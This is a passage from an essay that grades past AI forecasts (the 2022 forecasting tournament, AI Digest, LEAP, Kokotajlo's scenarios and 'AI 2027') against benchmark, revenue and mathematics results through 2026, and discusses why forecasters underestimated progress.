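| MATH | Problems from high school mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognizing images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

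Progress on the MATH benchmark surprised forecasters most. Computer science students had scored between 40% and 90% on it, while the best AI of early 2021 scored about 7%. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought a score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model then scored 50.3%.

Google published that result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited a day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic instead of far too pessimistic. Their longer-range forecasts were too pessimistic either way, because they had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected progress even that fast.

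To check whether the forecasters had just been careless, Steinhardt looked at people with more reason to try hard. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Lifland had also entered the Hypermind contest, and later called his MATH prediction "quite poor". Hypermind had limited how widely he could spread his probability, but he thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

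Some forecasters learned quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own predictions for the following June, which he reviewed in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, close to the middle of his forecast, and the MMLU score was also well within his range. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU.

### The 2022 tournament

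In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened.

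| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score that AI reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The MMLU score that AI reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by much more. Steinhardt found a partial explanation for the forecasts on the MATH benchmark. In the first round, around July 2022, superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best score in 2024 would be below 55%. They don't seem to have accounted for Minerva's score of 50.3%, which was published at about the same time. The experts may have done better just because they had heard about that result.

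The groups made a larger error about the cost of training. Both predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023 Cotra found this far too low and expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. The leading companies can now afford runs costing more than 50 times the tournament's higher figure.

The participants overestimated progress in two technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

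Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known outcomes, which covered all subjects. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, that nothing would change and that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. These results support methods that extend a trend, such as those based on METR's time horizons, but only mildly, because some of the simple rules' success came on questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events.

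### A good year for the median

The forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict the coming year. Epoch AI compared the answers of 421 people with what happened.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
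| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

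The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a little high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points low on Cybench. Epoch AI read a few dozen people's explanations of their Cybench forecasts and found that some had not looked at the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might invite scrutiny. These forecasters misjudged the companies' behavior rather than the models' abilities.

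Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because their $4.7 billion baseline was out of date. OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. Even with the correct baseline, many respondents' forecasts would have been too low, because they expected revenue to double or triple and it grew about 4.8-fold.

A group's median forecast can be accurate even when its members are overconfident. Late in 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) points out that their ranges for how AI would rank in a programming contest were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people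 who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models were a fad.

### Todd's scoring of the LEAP forecasts

Forecasts for 2026 underestimated AI progress, as in 2022. Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

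| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd; most panelists expected less) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 (Todd) | On track |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
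| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

LEAP's panel compares poorly with the AI Digest's respondents. More than half a year before Todd joined LEAP, those respondents predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Most of LEAP's panelists later predicted a lower score for a date one year later. The AI Digest found its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they probably followed AI more closely than the average panelist. They also tended to expect general AI soon, but that doesn't seem to be why they did well, since respondents who expected machines able to do every task by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

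LEAP's medians also hide a lot of disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. Some panelists therefore expected much faster progress than the median forecast, but the median doesn't identify them.

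According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and AI experts fell in between. If a leader said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. AI experts also did better than superforecasters on AI questions in the 2022 tournament.

He attributes his slow forecasts partly to uncertainty about the trend. In early 2025, he didn't know whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older one, so he often predicted something in between. The difference is large even over 18 months, when a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold and one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold.

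His other mistake was to think of benchmark scores in percentage points. A score that rises from 2% to 4% may later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time. A forecaster who adds two points each time would expect 12%.

Todd scored his own forecasts, and he had argued publicly in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he reports the results that went against him. Two of his five formal forecasts were much too slow, and three fell within his range. One of those three was a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

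Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd had written that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. This does little to show whose forecasts are better, since Kokotajlo and Erdil could both have made the same prediction. Murphy and colleagues report a more informative forecast from LEAP's experts, whose median was that AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. AI use had reached 5.7% of tasks by the end of 2025, more than most forecasters expected by then, but it would still have to triple to match that forecast.

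### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest errors were about new mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054, about 29 years later. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 21 months after the survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

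People who had more time to think about the question also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving one by December 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he had thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

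Todd's reasoning was sensible, and many forecasters use similar reasoning to expect a long wait between good benchmark scores and useful research. The wait was short in mathematics, but this is weaker evidence about fields where computers can't check the answers.

Researchers surveyed in 2016 made fairly accurate forecasts overall, according to Planned Obsolescence, but AI then progressed faster than they expected in language and programming and more slowly in robotics and games. Correcting every forecast for the errors about mathematics could therefore make those about robotics too optimistic. By 2022, researchers' forecasts were less accurate. A few months before ChatGPT came out, they still thought it would be years before AI could write a high school history essay.

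Some predictions about mathematics are hard to score even afterward. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When AI began to prove dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had been wrong, but Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) explains that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

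In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of the next five years. He predicted that by 2023 companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model. He also predicted that chatbots would be fun to talk to but erratic, and that people would get more out of models by having them work through problems in many steps. He was roughly right about all of this, but he underestimated progress at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. He expected AI to match human experts at it in 2025, but Meta's Cicero reached a strong human level by late 2022.

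He was too pessimistic about politics. Much of the story is about AI propaganda and censorship dividing the internet into ideological territories, but AI has not had an effect on that scale. According to Second Thoughts, one of the *AI 2027* writers has acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than feared.

The scenario gave no probabilities for its events, so nobody can score it, and readers will disagree about how much each correct prediction should count. A prediction deserves more credit if few people expected the event at the time. Forecasting huge training budgets in 2021 was bolder than forecasting coding agents in April 2025, when companies had already begun to sell them.

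People also pay attention to *What 2026 Looks Like* because its predictions turned out well. If a hundred people had written such scenarios in 2021, one would probably look impressive by now even if nobody had any special skill. Kokotajlo's next scenario is a fairer test because he was already known for forecasting when it came out.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many dated numbers. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, turned them into a single measure, the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. When reality has reached a predicted value late, the idea is simple:

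pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it actually took

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out at the start of April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as predicted.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario also had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model. That was only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the original graph, which the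 group had drawn incorrectly.

Averaging these measures gave a pace of roughly 65%, but the result depends on the averaging method. If four predictions about computing power are exactly on pace and one about valuations has a pace of 0.33, the average of all five predictions is 0.87, while the average of the two categories is 0.67. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by category and a mean of 75% by individual prediction. They preferred the lower, less flattering figure.

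A preliminary analysis in July raised the grade to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. If events from April 2025 onward kept moving at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, AI would reach those two points on the following dates.

| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
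|---|---|---|
| 100% (*AI 2027*) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the estimate in the last row was somewhat too early because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After adjusting for the slowdown, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

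A pace below 100% means that the scenario was too fast, as its writers said when they published it. The AIs in the story pass human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time was 2028. The middle of that year is 39 months after publication, which implies a pace of about 70%. Lifland's median of 2031 implies about 36%. So far, progress has been at least as fast as Kokotajlo expected and about twice as fast as Lifland expected.

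Outsiders have graded the scenario differently because they checked different predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario had scheduled for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, a month late. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* looked at two benchmarks for AI agents and estimated that agents might take six months to reach scores the scenario had expected in three.

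Some of the scenario's errors were about the gap between companies and how much they earn, rather than the speed of AI progress. It gave one fictional company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but according to AI Futures Project, the leading American companies are within about two months of one another. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

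The measure closest to Kokotajlo's argument, how much AI speeds up AI research, is the hardest to grade. In February the group graded its pace at only 17%. In a reply to Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers explained that nobody can observe this speed-up directly. The grade was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025, not because the help had grown slowly. Nine months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. A swing this large is a reason to distrust both figures.

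### From benchmark scores to a date

The many forecasts that were too slow are less independent than they look. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI outcomes chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were unrelated, these forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the forecasters' whole view of AI would be indefensible. But better language models raise scores on all four tests at once. If an olympiad gold medal, the least likely outcome, always came with the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The forecasters still missed badly, but they made something closer to one large error than four separate ones.

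Several of these forecasters also graded their own predictions, so the grades may be generous. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, lists 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The latest round had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, a success rate of 20%, or 45% if each partial hit counts as half. The report gives a reason for each grade so that readers can disagree, and Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of their grades.

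Better test scores may also bring less practical change than people expect. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 69 questions from a Metaculus tournament it commissioned in 2019. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated growth in economic indicators, but the error was small enough that it could be chance. Patel similarly thinks recent models are becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

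Revenue is the main evidence against Patel's view. Even the AI Digest's optimistic forecasters expected the companies to earn only about half of what they did in 2025, so customers evidently found the models more useful than forecasters had expected. The Metaculus review is also dated, since most of its questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. Some of its questions about computing power concerned supercomputers that have little to do with AI.

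Benchmarks may favor the skills that companies train for. Epoch AI checked four measures for a recent acceleration, and one of them, WeirdML V2, showed none. On that test, a model gets five attempts to write working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their training on such conditions, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If that explanation is right, forecasters who extrapolate from the other three measures will overestimate progress on unfamiliar work.

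Even an excellent short-term forecasting record may not indicate who has the best long-term views. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Forecasters who had anticipated the progress on the MATH benchmark were not consistently more or less worried than those who had not.

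The long-term answers also shifted with the wording. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or has an equally profound effect. The definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

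On the Bostrom question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance for 2030 and AI experts gave 9%, though only five experts answered. The superforecasters' record on AI is a good reason to think 1% is too low, but we can't tell from it what the right number is. Forecasters whose dates depended on slow progress in mathematics and coding should now choose earlier ones. Erdil's date depends more on everyday planning and physical skill, which none of these contests measured well.
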